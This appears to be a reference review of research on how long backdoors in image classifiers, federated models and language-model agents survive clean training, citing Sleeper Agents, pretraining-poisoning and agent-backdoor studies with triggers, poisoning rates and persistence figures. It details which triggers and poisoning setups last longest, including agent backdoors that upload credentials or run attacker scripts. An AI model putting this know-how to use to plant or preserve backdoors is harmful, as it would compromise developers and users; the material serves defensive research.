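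Forgetting also depends on the angle φ between the tasks. Evron and colleagues found that one round of new training damages an old task most when the angle is intermediate. If each task consists of a single example, the damage is proportional to (sin φ cos φ)², which is greatest at 45°. At a small angle, the old solution nearly fits the new example and needs little correction. Near 90°, the correction is larger but barely affects the old example. *Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks*, the 2022 paper on linear models trained on two tasks in turn, reports that a model with enough parameters had low error on both tasks after learning the second.

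Zhang, Cheng and colleagues applied the same reasoning to backdoors in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*. They approximated a network as a linear function of its weights near the backdoored state. If clean training then moves the weights at a right angle to ∇F for every triggered input, the dot product of the weight change and ∇F is zero, so the network's output on those inputs stays exactly the same. Under these assumptions, a backdoor survives any amount of clean training.

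Zhang and colleagues also trained a real network, an image classifier, for 10 passes on data poisoned with a patch trigger and then for 100 passes on clean data only. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 91%, and the attack success rate was 100% at both points. At the end, the angle between the backdoor and clean gradients was 72.6°. They treat about 70° as close enough to a right angle in a deep network, but the cosine of 72.6° is 0.30, so the overlap is far from zero and the theorem applies only loosely. The backdoor may have weakened considerably without lowering the attack success rate.

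Li and colleagues used the same kind of trigger on the same image dataset and saw the ASR fall over 14 updates of five passes each, 70 passes in total. Their images changed with every update, while the other classifier trained on the same clean images 100 times. This difference fits the projection argument, but the comparison isn't controlled because the networks and training settings also differed.

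Weight decay partly restores the guarantee. It penalises large weights, so a linear model's loss again has a single lowest point, where w₂ = 0 if the clean data contains no trigger pattern. The slope along the valley floor is gentle because it comes only from λ. This argument fails for a deep network, because its loss can have several separate low regions and weight decay need not move the model from one to another. Clean updates are therefore not guaranteed to remove a backdoor from a large network, even if they usually weaken it.

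### A toy model of the decline

The simplest description of fading treats each clean update as removing a fixed share d of the backdoor's strength s:

s after n updates = (1 − d)ⁿ · s₀

This is a toy model with invented numbers. The share of the backdoor's strength lost in each update, d, combines the effects of everything that happens during that update, including the number of steps, the step size, weight decay and interference. With d = 0.02, strength falls by half after ln 2/(−ln 0.98) ≈ 34 updates, whatever its initial value.

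The ASR follows a different curve. Suppose again that the trigger must overcome a lead that averages five points across pictures, with a standard deviation of one point, and that the backdoor starts with a strength of ten points.

| Clean updates | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength (points) | 10 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| ASR (%) | 100 | 99.9 | 95 | 68 | 29 | 9 | 2 | 0.1 |

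The backdoor loses a third of its strength in the first 20 updates, but the ASR drops by only five percentage points. Over the next 30 updates, the ASR falls from 95% to 9%. It falls faster because the backdoor's strength has reached the range where most pictures' leads lie, not because the updates have changed. By update 60 the ASR is 2%, although the backdoor still has 30% of its original strength.

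In this model, the backdoor lasts 34 updates at a threshold of 50%. Doubling its initial strength to 20 points adds one half-life, extending its lifespan to 68 updates. To last 340 updates, it would need about a thousand times the strength that just reaches the threshold. If each update removes 4% of the strength instead of 2%, the 34-update lifespan falls to 17.

A single value of d is unrealistic, because a trigger usually affects many directions in the weights. Clean data vary a lot along some of these directions and hardly at all along others. In the two-weight formula, a direction with a large E[x²] fades quickly, and a direction with an E[x²] near zero fades only through weight decay. Suppose six of the ten points of strength lie in fast directions that lose 10% per update, and four lie in slow directions that lose 0.2%. The ASR is then 84% after 10 updates, 33% after 20 and 11% after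 40. After that it falls very slowly, to 6% after 80 updates and 1% after 200.

An early measurement would underestimate how long this backdoor lasts. Total strength falls from 10 points to 4.6 over the first 20 updates, a half-life of about 18 updates. Extending that trend to update 80 would give a strength of 0.4 and an ASR of practically zero, but the actual strength would be 3.4, nearly all of it in the slow directions.

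### What research on forgetting adds

Studies of ordinary forgetting can test parts of this explanation, since a backdoor is something a model has learned and is later no longer trained on. There is good evidence that fresh data matters. Bordt and colleagues trained a language model with 124 million parameters and planted benchmark questions in one stretch of its data, some of them 144 times. After a further 2.5 billion tokens of clean text, the model still did better on planted questions than on unseen ones. After about 12.5 billion, the advantage was gone, even for the questions repeated 144 times. In another run, they repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of supplying new text, and forgetting stalled before it was complete, much as the projection argument predicts.

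Larger models forget more slowly. When Bordt and colleagues inserted benchmark questions four times into the training of OLMo-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, its accuracy on them rose by 17 percentage points on average. After 25,000 further steps of clean training, 87% of that gain was gone, although about two points remained on two of the four benchmarks. A version with about a sixth as many parameters followed nearly the same forgetting curve over about a sixth as many tokens. If backdoors behave the same way, d is smaller in a larger model for the same amount of clean data.

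Bordt and colleagues measured how quickly models forget benchmark questions, but a backdoor with a rare trigger would probably fade more slowly. A benchmark question consists of ordinary words in ordinary combinations, so clean text constantly overlaps with it, but an attacker can choose a trigger that clean text almost never resembles. Bordt and colleagues warn that models might forget random strings and other unique information differently, and a rare trigger phrase is more like a random string than an exam question.

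*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) also supports the idea that a large network can hold old and new behaviour side by side. They trained small models mainly on English and then fine-tuned them on Spanish, penalising changes in each model's predictions on text it had generated earlier. A model with 6 million parameters and 17,000 training tokens per parameter had almost no spare capacity and could improve its Spanish only by losing English. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English. Spare capacity is therefore one condition for a backdoor to survive new learning, and many models have it.

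However, spare capacity alone doesn't preserve old behaviour. In a simpler test, Marek and colleagues taught a tiny model four tasks in turn, beginning with addition. With ordinary training, its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed. When they mixed in examples of those tasks that the model had generated, it forgot none of them. Mixing in old examples would best preserve a backdoor if they included the trigger. Text sampled from the model would rarely include it, but stored training data might still contain the poisoned samples.

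Experiments by Marek and colleagues also expose a weakness in the two-weight model. According to its formula, halving the step size and doubling the number of steps leaves the total fading almost unchanged. But when they fine-tuned models at different learning rates until all reached the same loss on Spanish, the models trained at higher rates had forgotten more English. Further reductions in the rate stopped making a difference only when it was already low. So d depends on how an update is carried out as well as on how much training it contains, and two updates on the same data can weaken a backdoor by different amounts.

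The further training that developers commonly use seems to cause less forgetting than many laboratory tests would suggest. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) measured forgetting across nearly 30 combinations of models and commonly used training methods. They counted questions that a model answered correctly before the training and wrongly afterwards, and corrected for lucky guesses. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and larger models generally forgot less. The researchers add that a wrong answer may mean only that the usual prompt no longer brings out the knowledge. For example, one model trained further on code mixed code into its answer to a question about a US president. Similarly, a lower ASR may not mean that the backdoor is gone, because ASR measures how the model responds to the trigger, not what remains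 in its weights.

Research on deliberate removal helps explain why ordinary clean updates remove backdoors so unevenly. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) treat removal as a new task that should make the model forget only the backdoor. They argue that this task must align closely with the backdoor while staying orthogonal to the clean task. In practice, the defender trains the model on correctly labelled pictures that have been altered to resemble triggered ones. Close alignment causes forgetting here because the correct labels contradict the backdoor, whereas the tasks studied by Evron and colleagues never contradict each other. An ordinary clean update includes pictures that contradict the backdoor, like the one of the yellow car, only by chance.

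## How fast backdoors fade in image classifiers and federated learning

The drifting-image experiments mentioned earlier appear in both the 2023 paper and its first draft, *Can Backdoor Attacks Survive Time-Varying Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). Both versions use two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The initial model, usually a small network called ResNet-9, was trained on half of the training pictures. The other half supplied up to 15 updates, and the pictures changed a little more before each one.

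In the 2023 version, the digits rotated by 4° per update and the photographs shifted slightly in hue. The attacker poisoned 10% of a dataset by default, using a patch, a faint overlay or a slight warping as the trigger. Li and colleagues averaged every result over five separately trained models. Nearly all the backdoors started with an ASR above 98%, except the warping trigger when it entered MNIST through an update, which started at 80.5%.

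The numbers below come from the 2022 version because it gives exact lifespans. Its default attack on CIFAR-10 poisoned 5% of the data with a 4 × 4-pixel yellow square, and the photographs rotated by 2° per update.

### Where the poison enters, what the trigger looks like and how far the data drift

When the attacker poisoned the initial training data, the ASR stayed above 75% for an average of 0.8 updates, above 50% for 4.8, and above 25% for 9.6. This quick early loss followed by a long tail looks more like the version of the toy model in which some of the backdoor's strength lies in fast directions and some in slow ones. With a single rate of decay, the toy model instead predicts a steep fall through the middle of the range.

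A backdoor planted in the first update lasted half as long as one planted in initial training, 2.4 updates at the 50% threshold. Li and colleagues suggest that initial training embeds the trigger more broadly in the model. But initial training on CIFAR-10 ran for 80 passes through the data, while an update ran for five. If both datasets held 25,000 pictures, each included 1,250 poisoned samples, and the model trained on them 16 times as often in initial training. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the first backdoor lasted longer because it was planted earlier or because the model trained on it more.

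Larger triggers lasted much longer. With poison in the initial training data, an 8 × 8 square survived 9.8 updates and a 16 × 16 square survived 13.6, close to the maximum of 14 the experiment could record. With poison in the first update, the same squares survived 5.0 and 12.2 updates. The 16 × 16 square covers a quarter of the photograph, so anyone who looked at the training data would notice it. The other triggers in the 2023 experiments showed the same trade-off between visibility and lifespan. A more opaque overlay or a stronger warp lasted longer, and the warp, the least visible of the three triggers, had the shortest lifespan.

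Backdoors faded faster under larger drift whether Li and colleagues rotated the pictures or changed their brightness, hue or saturation. These changes are smooth and artificial, and the researchers acknowledge that more realistic drift might give different results. Still, if a developer's data hardly change between updates, backdoors will probably fade more slowly than in these experiments.

Increasing each update from five passes over the same data to 20 shortened most backdoor lifespans only slightly, whereas a higher learning rate had a large effect. The researchers suspect that the weights get stuck near a local minimum of the loss. The projection argument is another reason to expect little change, since the extra passes use the same pictures.

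These results all come from fine-tuning on new data. When Li and colleagues instead retrained the model from scratch on all the old and new data, the ASR stayed at 100% because the poisoned samples were still in the training set.

### More poison can mean a shorter lifespan

The convex theory predicts that a backdoor lasts longer when the attacker poisons more of the data. The table shows the average backdoor lifespan on CIFAR-10 for different shares of poison, measured in updates at the 50% threshold. Li and colleagues tested the larger networks, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, only with poison in the first update.

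| Network and place of the poison | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, initial training | 7.4 | 6.6 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-9, first update | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| DenseNet-121, first update | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| ResNet-18, first update | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When ResNet-9's initial training data was poisoned, each increase in the amount of poison shortened the backdoor's lifespan. When its first update was poisoned, more poison mostly lengthened the lifespan, so at 20% poison the backdoor from the update outlasted the one from initial training. In DenseNet-121, the lifespan rose as the poison increased to 5%, then fell almost to zero with more. The rise and fall mentioned earlier from the 2023 version appeared with all three triggers on both datasets.

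Individual models varied a lot. With 10% poison in the initial training data, the mean was 3.0 updates and the standard deviation was 3.2. The difference between 1% and 20% poison in that row is much larger than this variation can easily explain, but neighbouring values in the table may not differ reliably.

For heavy poisoning to shorten a backdoor's lifespan, it must also change how fast the backdoor fades or how the rest of the model responds to clean updates. Greater strength alone can't shorten the lifespan, because a strong backdoor would at some point weaken to the level at which a weaker one started, and from there it would last just as long.

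One possible explanation is that poisoned pictures replace clean ones. At 20% poison, an initial dataset of 25,000 pictures has only 20,000 clean ones. The model then learns less about ordinary pictures, so the first clean updates may have to change its weights more and overwrite more of the backdoor. This would fit the contrast between the two ResNet-9 rows, because a model that receives poison in an update has already trained on a full clean dataset. It doesn't explain why the lifespan collapsed in DenseNet-121. Adding poisoned samples without removing clean ones would test this idea.

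Alternatively, heavy poisoning may lead the network to store the backdoor in different weights. With many poisoned examples, the network might tie the trigger to features that ordinary pictures also use, and clean updates change those features quickly. Measuring the angle between clean and backdoor gradients at several poisoning rates could show whether this happens. Both explanations are untested.

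Deliberate attempts to repair models provide independent support for the pattern. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) tests fine-tuning on clean data after four attacks, each at different poisoning rates. For three of the attacks, including a patch and an overlay, fine-tuning worked when at least 10% of the training data was poisoned and mostly failed at 5% or less. For the fourth, it worked at 5% and failed below that. In one exception, a trigger had a low ASR after fine-tuning even though only 0.5% of the data was poisoned.

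At the high shares, retraining only the network's last layer, which turns the features computed by earlier layers into a class, cut the ASR below 5% and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. The earlier layers must still have encoded what a triggered picture really showed, or the new last layer couldn't have classified it correctly. At low shares the same repair failed, so the backdoor was probably in earlier layers or more mixed up with ordinary features.

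In a larger test, a backdoor from a small share of poisoned data was also hard to remove. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) describes a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-1K, a dataset of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, with 2,000 poisoned samples (about 0.16% of the data). Removing the backdoor completely by fine-tuning, without losing too much accuracy, took about 40% of the clean training set, or 512,466 photographs (256 for every poisoned sample). The same type of network lost its backdoor at the first update in the CIFAR-10 experiments, so the architecture alone doesn't determine how long a backdoor lasts.

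### A single poisoned round in federated learning

In federated learning, the clean updates come from honest participants. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested an attacker who took part in only one round and scaled up its update so that averaging would not dilute it. They then followed the model for 95 more rounds.

"How To Backdoor Federated Learning" tested an image classifier with 2.7 million parameters and a word predictor with 10 million. The classifier was trained on CIFAR-10 by 100 participants, with the server picking ten per round. The word predictor was trained on the posts of 83,293 Reddit users, with 100 picked per round. In both models, the ASR reached almost 100% immediately after the attacker submitted one scaled-up update, then fell gradually, while clean accuracy stayed the same. An attacker who only poisoned its own training data, without scaling up the update, failed to plant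 a backdoor in one round.

How fast a backdoor faded depended on its trigger. Of the three image backdoors, the one triggered by a striped wall behind a car lasted longer than the one triggered by a green car, even though CIFAR-10 contained only 12 photographs with the striped wall and 30 with a green car. In the word predictor, backdoors faded faster if the trigger was a common phrase, such as "like driving", or if the attacker's word was fairly rare, such as "Jeep". The backdoor that completed "like driving" with "Jeep" still stayed effective for more than 20 rounds.

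Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that honest participants' data overwrite a backdoor sooner when the data resemble its trigger. This would make a backdoor triggered by green cars fade sooner than one triggered by a striped wall behind a car, because green cars look more like other cars. A backdoor triggered by the phrase "like driving" would also fade relatively quickly, because many people follow that phrase with a word other than the attacker's. In the two-weight model, a more common trigger corresponds to a larger E[x₂²], which makes the backdoor shrink faster.

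This remains a hypothesis, because the researchers didn't vary the similarity while holding everything else fixed. The image results are also coarse, because each ASR comes from 1,000 rotated and cropped copies of three photographs that the attacker hadn't trained on.

The word predictor provides more direct evidence. About 94% of its weights are word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words, and each participant changes only the embeddings of words in their own posts. If nobody uses the words in a rare trigger, most of the weights that store the backdoor keep the values the attacker gave them.

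The image classifier's ASR dropped soon after the attack and then rose again without any new poison. According to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the attacker had used a low learning rate to find a backdoored model close to the existing one, and most nearby models had no backdoor. Honest updates first moved the shared model away from the backdoored one, but further training from there was likely to lead back to a backdoored model. So a low ASR shortly after an attack doesn't prove that the backdoor is fading for good. The backdoor's lifespan is also ambiguous, since the ASR can cross the threshold more than once.

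A federated round involves much less training than an update in the drifting-image experiments. Ten participants with about 500 pictures each, trained for two passes, process about 10,000 pictures per round. A full update makes five passes over 25,000 pictures and so processes 125,000, or about 12 rounds' worth. With the image experiment's settings, the federated server also moved the shared model only a tenth of the way towards the average of the local models each round, whereas in the word experiment it moved the model almost all the way.

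An attacker who returns can renew the backdoor before it fades. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured the mean ASR over 100 rounds for attackers who controlled different shares of the participants. In the image experiment, an attacker who controlled 1% of participants achieved the same high ASR as one who controlled 20% but only poisoned their data. That 1% is one participant, and the server picks that participant once every ten rounds on average, so the backdoor has to survive the clean rounds in between.

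The eight attackers in the word experiment depended even more on the backdoor lasting, because the server picked one of them only about once in 100 rounds. The number of attackers that data poisoning would need for the same result is less certain. The paper's introduction gives 400, but its results section gives 2.5% of participants, or about 2,100.

### Later federated experiments

Newer experiments mostly confirm that ordinary backdoors fade after the attacker leaves, but how long this takes varies enormously. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested several attacks under the same conditions because earlier studies had used different numbers of attackers, attack timings and data distributions, which made them hard to compare. Some of those studies also contained errors, including one that used the same data to train and test its backdoor.

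The main experiments started from a fully trained model. Attackers controlled 10% of the participants for 300 rounds, and the server then ran 300 clean rounds. The table shows results for plain averaging with no defence. FEMNIST contains characters handwritten by 3,550 people, each of whom acts as one participant. The starting ASR is the average over the last 30 rounds of the attack, and the lifespans use a threshold of 50%.

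| Trigger | CIFAR-10, starting ASR | CIFAR-10, lifespan | FEMNIST, starting ASR | FEMNIST, lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 58% | 263 | 65% | 48 |
| Patch split among attackers | 38% | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| Unusual whole images | 47% | 0 | 92% | 198 |
| Optimised trigger (A3FL) | 97% | 299 | 60% | 40 |
| Optimised trigger (IBA) | 100% | 299 | 98% | 299 |

The fixed patch lasted more than five times as long on CIFAR-10 as on FEMNIST, although its initial ASR was slightly lower on CIFAR-10. The two experiments used different networks and numbers of participants, so the cause is unclear. One untested explanation is that pen strokes in ordinary handwriting resemble parts of the patch more often than ordinary photographs do.

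Dao and colleagues conclude that unusual whole images generally make more persistent triggers than patches. They argue that a patched picture still shows an ordinary object, and clean training keeps strengthening the link between that object and its correct label, which competes with the backdoor. Unusual images face less of this competition. The FEMNIST results support this conclusion. On CIFAR-10, the ASR for unusual images never rose above 50.5%, so their lifespan of zero at a 50% threshold is mainly because the backdoor was weak from the start.

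The long lifespans of optimised triggers should also be interpreted cautiously, because part of their persistence comes from a weakness of the ordinary model. On CIFAR-10, such triggers reached an ASR of up to 60% before the attackers had poisoned anything, because they exploited features that the clean model already associated with the target class. Clean updates that undo the poisoning would not remove this existing weakness.

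When the server damped its updates in these experiments, applying only a tenth of the average update as in the image experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the patch backdoor formed more slowly but lasted longer than it did with larger steps.

Studies that propose new attacks give a similar range. In *SPA* (2025), the ASR of most older attacks dropped rapidly during the roughly 900 rounds of testing that followed a 100-round attack. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports a gradual decline for an ordinary patch after 400 rounds of attack. Both papers also present attacks designed to last, which held for about 900 rounds or more. In *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025), a single malicious client took part in each of the first 300 rounds, and after 600 clean rounds the ASR was still above 50% in half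 of the scenarios. Researchers who introduce an attack have a reason to choose conditions that suit it, so the common tests by Dao and colleagues are a fairer way to compare triggers.

How long a backdoor appears to last can depend heavily on the ASR threshold. In *STAIN-FL*, Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026) trained a video-surveillance model with four clients to detect incidents such as assaults and robberies. One client taught the model to treat incidents in low light as normal, and concentrated its changes in the weights that honest clients update least. Across 20 configurations, the ASR was above 50% in only 1 to 10 rounds after the attack, but above 25% in 272 to 387 rounds.

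Kaur and colleagues report two different figures for how long the backdoor lasted when the malicious client attacked only intermittently and the server used plain averaging. They counted an average of 336 rounds with an ASR above 25%, but also report that the ASR fell below 25% for good after 120 rounds on average. Both can't be true of the same raw curve, so the second figure presumably comes from a smoothed one, with individual rounds still rising above 25%. A clean model would also miss some incidents in poor light, so ordinary error may account for some of these later rounds.

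## How fast backdoors fade in language models

To see how long a backdoor would last, Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia 6.9B to switch from English to German at a trigger, using three data mixtures that differed in the density and frequency of poisoned batches. Once the attack success rate was close to 100% for each mixture, they continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. Each step processes 1,024 samples of 2,048 tokens, so 1,700 steps cover about 3.6 billion tokens, far more than a typical fine-tuning update.

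The attack success rate (ASR) fell slowly, at a different pace for each mixture. One backdoor's ASR fell faster than another's at first, but was the higher of the two after 3,000 steps.

### Why one half-life can't describe these curves

If the ASR itself had a constant half-life, two curves that both started at 100% would never cross, because the one with the shorter half-life would be lower at every later step. The Pythia curves did cross, so at least one of them must have had a different shape.

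Curves can cross if the half-life instead describes the decay of the backdoor's hidden strength. In this invented example, the trigger must again overcome an average lead of five points, with a standard deviation of one.

| Clean steps | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR of backdoor A (strength 7.5, half-life 6,000 steps) | 99% | 95% | 83% | 62% | 39% |
| ASR of backdoor B (strength 14, half-life 2,000 steps) | 100% | 100% | 98% | 48% | 7% |

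Backdoor A starts weaker than backdoor B but fades more slowly. The two are hard to tell apart at the start, and testing them after 2,000 steps would wrongly suggest that B will last longer. Describing each backdoor requires at least two numbers, its initial strength and its rate of fading, and more if its strength is split between fast-fading and slow-fading directions.

Souly and colleagues suggest that persistence may not be a single property by which backdoors can be ranked from weak to strong. They had only three mixtures and aren't confident about how the arrangement of the poison affects the later decline.

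### Logarithmic and exponential decline

In another run, Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on five fully poisoned batches at step 142,000 of 143,000, then finished the originalschedule with 995 clean steps. The ASR fell roughly logarithmically. A logarithmic decline lowers the ASR by the same number of percentage points with every tenfold increase in steps, whereas an exponential decline removes the same share of what is left with every additional thousand steps. The table compares two invented curves that both reach 70% after 1,000 steps.

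| Clean steps | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic decline | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Exponential decline | 99.6% | 96% | 70% | 3% | 0% |

On the exponential curve, the ASR halves about every 1,900 steps, and the backdoor is practically gone by step 10,000, while on the logarithmic curve it still works more than half the time at that point. A developer who measured the ASR only once, after 1,000 steps, couldn't tell which curve it was following. Earlier measurements would help, because on the logarithmic curve the ASR has already fallen 20 points by step 100.

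One would expect a logarithmic decline if a backdoor's strength is spread over many directions that fade at very different rates. But the Pythia run ended after 995 clean steps, so it can't show whether the ASR would have kept falling this slowly. The learning rate was also at its lowest at that point in training, and a higher one would probably have weakened the backdoor faster.

Near-trigger accuracy dipped during the poisoning, then returned to nearly 100% well before the attack success rate (ASR) fell. Clean training therefore made the backdoor more precise while the exact trigger still worked.

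### Fine-tuning on clean examples

Souly and colleagues saw a much more complete decline when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They first trained the model to refuse harmful requests unless the requests contained the trigger, then trained it on harmless instructions only. After 100,000 of these clean examples, the ASR was close to zero regardless of the number of poisoned samples.

The paper equates the 100,000 examples with 32,000 steps, but with its batch size of 32 and single pass through the data, they would take 3,125 steps. The 32,000 figure is probably a mistake, so the number of examples is safer to cite.

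The harmless instructions contained neither the trigger nor harmful requests, so they never directly contradicted the backdoor. However, the original Llama model already refused the harmful requests used in this experiment, so the backdoor only had to weaken enough for the refusals to return. Pythia could also return to its earlier behaviour of continuing in English, but its ASR fell much more slowly. The two experiments differ in learning rate, kind of data, amount of poison and backdoor behaviour, and nobody has separated their effects.

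The effect of fresh data is clearer in an experiment with software agents, language models that edit and run code. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor that made an agent upload a file of credentials when it read a certain comment in the code. The ASR was 100% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each model for 3,000 steps on recordings of solved programming tasks, eight per step, and the ASR fell to 8%, 20% and 7% respectively.

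The attack success rate (ASR) for the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 100% to 20% in 3,000 steps, a half-life of about 1,300 steps. At that rate, another 3,100 steps should have brought it down to about 4%, but with the same 5,000 recordings it fell only to 17%. Two further runs started from a checkpoint near the end of this training. The ASR was still 16% after 800 more steps on the old recordings, but it was 2% after 3,100 steps on 4,871 new ones.

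This fits the projection argument and the stalled forgetting that Bordt and colleagues saw with repeated text. But the new recordings also differed in showing failed attempts at the tasks, and that branch ran for longer. Each ASR comes from 100 triggered inputs, so the drop from 20% to 17% could be chance, but the drop from 17% to 2% is too large to be chance.

The ASR that remains after a fixed amount of clean training is also hard to predict. When Zhan and colleagues used an earlier split of their data, in which the sets partly overlapped, the same procedure left the 7-billion-parameter model with an ASR of 40% instead of 20%, and the smallest model with 49% instead of 8%. The ASR also depended on the trigger's position. In the main experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model's ASR was 20% when triggers appeared at random points in the agent's work, but 2% when the trigger appeared at the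 earliest possible point.

### Does post-training remove a backdoor?

After pretraining, developers turn a language model into an assistant or agent through post-training. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and may then add preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, reinforcement learning, or both. Researchers have reported that backdoors disappear during post-training in some cases and survive it in others.

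Souly and colleagues found that simulated safety training, using German questions answered in English, weakened the German-switching backdoor. In Pythia, 2,000 such examples brought the attack success rate (ASR) almost to zero, whether or not the model had first learned to follow instructions from 52,000 ordinary examples. In GPT-3.5-turbo, which they had backdoored through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, 100 examples cut the ASR to below 30% but didn't eliminate it.

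This test favoured the defender because the training examples contradicted the backdoor's exact behaviour, which was answering in German. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't choose examples this well. The 2,000 examples never contained the trigger and filled only 250 small batches, yet they weakened the backdoor more than the billions of tokens of ordinary text in the pretraining runs did.

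In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested several kinds of behaviour under the same post-training. They pretrained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference training, both using helpfulness and safety data.

- A backdoor that produced gibberish survived, and triggered prompts gave gibberish up to 100% of the time.
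- A backdoor that made the model repeat its prompt, which could expose private instructions, also survived. In models with more than a billion parameters, it leaked more text than a handwritten attack on clean models did.
- A backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests had no consistent effect on the share of unsafe answers.

A fourth attack also survived. It made models favour certain products or false claims, but it had no trigger, so it wasn't a backdoor. Producing gibberish was the most durable behaviour, surviving even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.

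The third backdoor hadn't vanished completely. When a harmful request included the trigger, the poisoned model often produced broken text that a clean model did not, so it still responded to the trigger, but no longer in the way the attacker intended. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes similarly mixed results after a deliberate repair, in which the defender installs a harmless backdoor to try to overwrite the unknown one. The original backdoor disappeared, survived in full, survived in part, or began to trigger the newly installed behaviour, and these four outcomes occurred at comparable rates. An ASR that counts only the attacker's original behaviour would miss a trigger that now causes a different one.

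The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive post-training comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). According to Souly and colleagues, Hubinger's team fine-tuned an Anthropic Claude model to show two kinds of backdoor behaviour, such as inserting vulnerabilities into code. Both persisted through standard post-training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning weakened the backdoors more than other methods, especially in smaller models.

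### A backdoor that appears during clean training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed backdoors from pretraining to a finished agent. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1% of the data poisoned, and then turned them into agents that write terminal commands. The backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's script. Its trigger was either a rare string or an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name.

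The table gives the largest model's mean results over three training runs. Elsewhere in this reference, ASR is based on one attempt. The paper's headline figures instead count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produces the malicious command.

| Trigger | Attempts | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
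| File path | 1 | 3.8% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| File path | 32 | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 1 | 0.0% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Rare string | 32 | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

The ASR rose during supervised fine-tuning, even though the data were clean. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model hadn't yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and gives commands. Fine-tuning taught it the format, which allowed the backdoor to take effect. The backdoor may also have weakened during fine-tuning, but we can't tell from the ASR, because the test before fine-tuning mostly measured whether the model could act as an agent at all.

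For a rare string, if 32 attempts each had an independent chance of about 2%, at least one would succeed on roughly 40% of prompts. In fact, at least one succeeded on 10.5% of prompts, so the successes were concentrated on a small set of them. An attacker who can retry on one prompt therefore gains less than the average success rate suggests, unless that prompt is a vulnerable one.

These figures apply to poisoned documents that stated the backdoor's rule in ordinary prose. When the documents imitated conversations, the ASR after post-training stayed below 4% even with 32 attempts. But Zhang and colleagues also used imitated conversations, and their gibberish backdoor survived almost intact. A model can probably retain a tendency to produce gibberish more easily than a tendency to produce an exact command in a new format.

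### Reinforcement learning mostly leaves the remainder

Reinforcement learning had little effect on backdoors in Hu and colleagues' experiment, and Zhan and colleagues found the same in their agents. Over 150 steps of reinforcement learning on programming tasks, the three attack success rates went from 8%, 20% and 7% to 7%, 20% and 8%.

The ASR rose in some tests, with the largest increase, from 51% to 70%, in the 7-billion-parameter model trained on the overlapping data, when the trigger was at the earliest possible point. Zhan and colleagues note that one of the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* also became slightly more effective during reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues considered both noise and the model's improved ability as explanations for that increase, and the cause of the newer increases is equally unclear.

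One likely reason for the small changes is that this stage moved the weights very little. Zhan and colleagues used a learning rate 100 times lower than in supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues only halved the rate from their supervised stage, but they trained on just 200 tasks. Neither set of tasks contained the trigger, so the agent was never penalised for responding to it. Longer or more varied reinforcement learning might have a larger effect.

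### How far the results conflict

Hu and colleagues list the work by Souly and colleagues among the studies in which poison survived post-training, but Souly and colleagues report that the poison in their pretraining attacks did not survive it. The studies' results conflict less than this disagreement suggests, because the experiments differed in almost every respect.

| Study | Largest model | When the backdoor entered | Clean training afterwards | What remained |
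|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, Pythia | 6.9 billion parameters | Pretraining, in dense batches | 2,000 examples that contradict the behaviour | Almost nothing |
| Zhang and colleagues | 7 billion | Throughout pretraining | Supervised and preference training | Gibberish and prompt copying, but not harmful compliance |
| Hubinger and colleagues | A Claude model | Fine-tuning | Standard safety training | Both behaviours, more in larger models |
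| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | Throughout pretraining | About 11,000 supervised steps, then two short stages | ASR of 51% or 2%, depending on the trigger |
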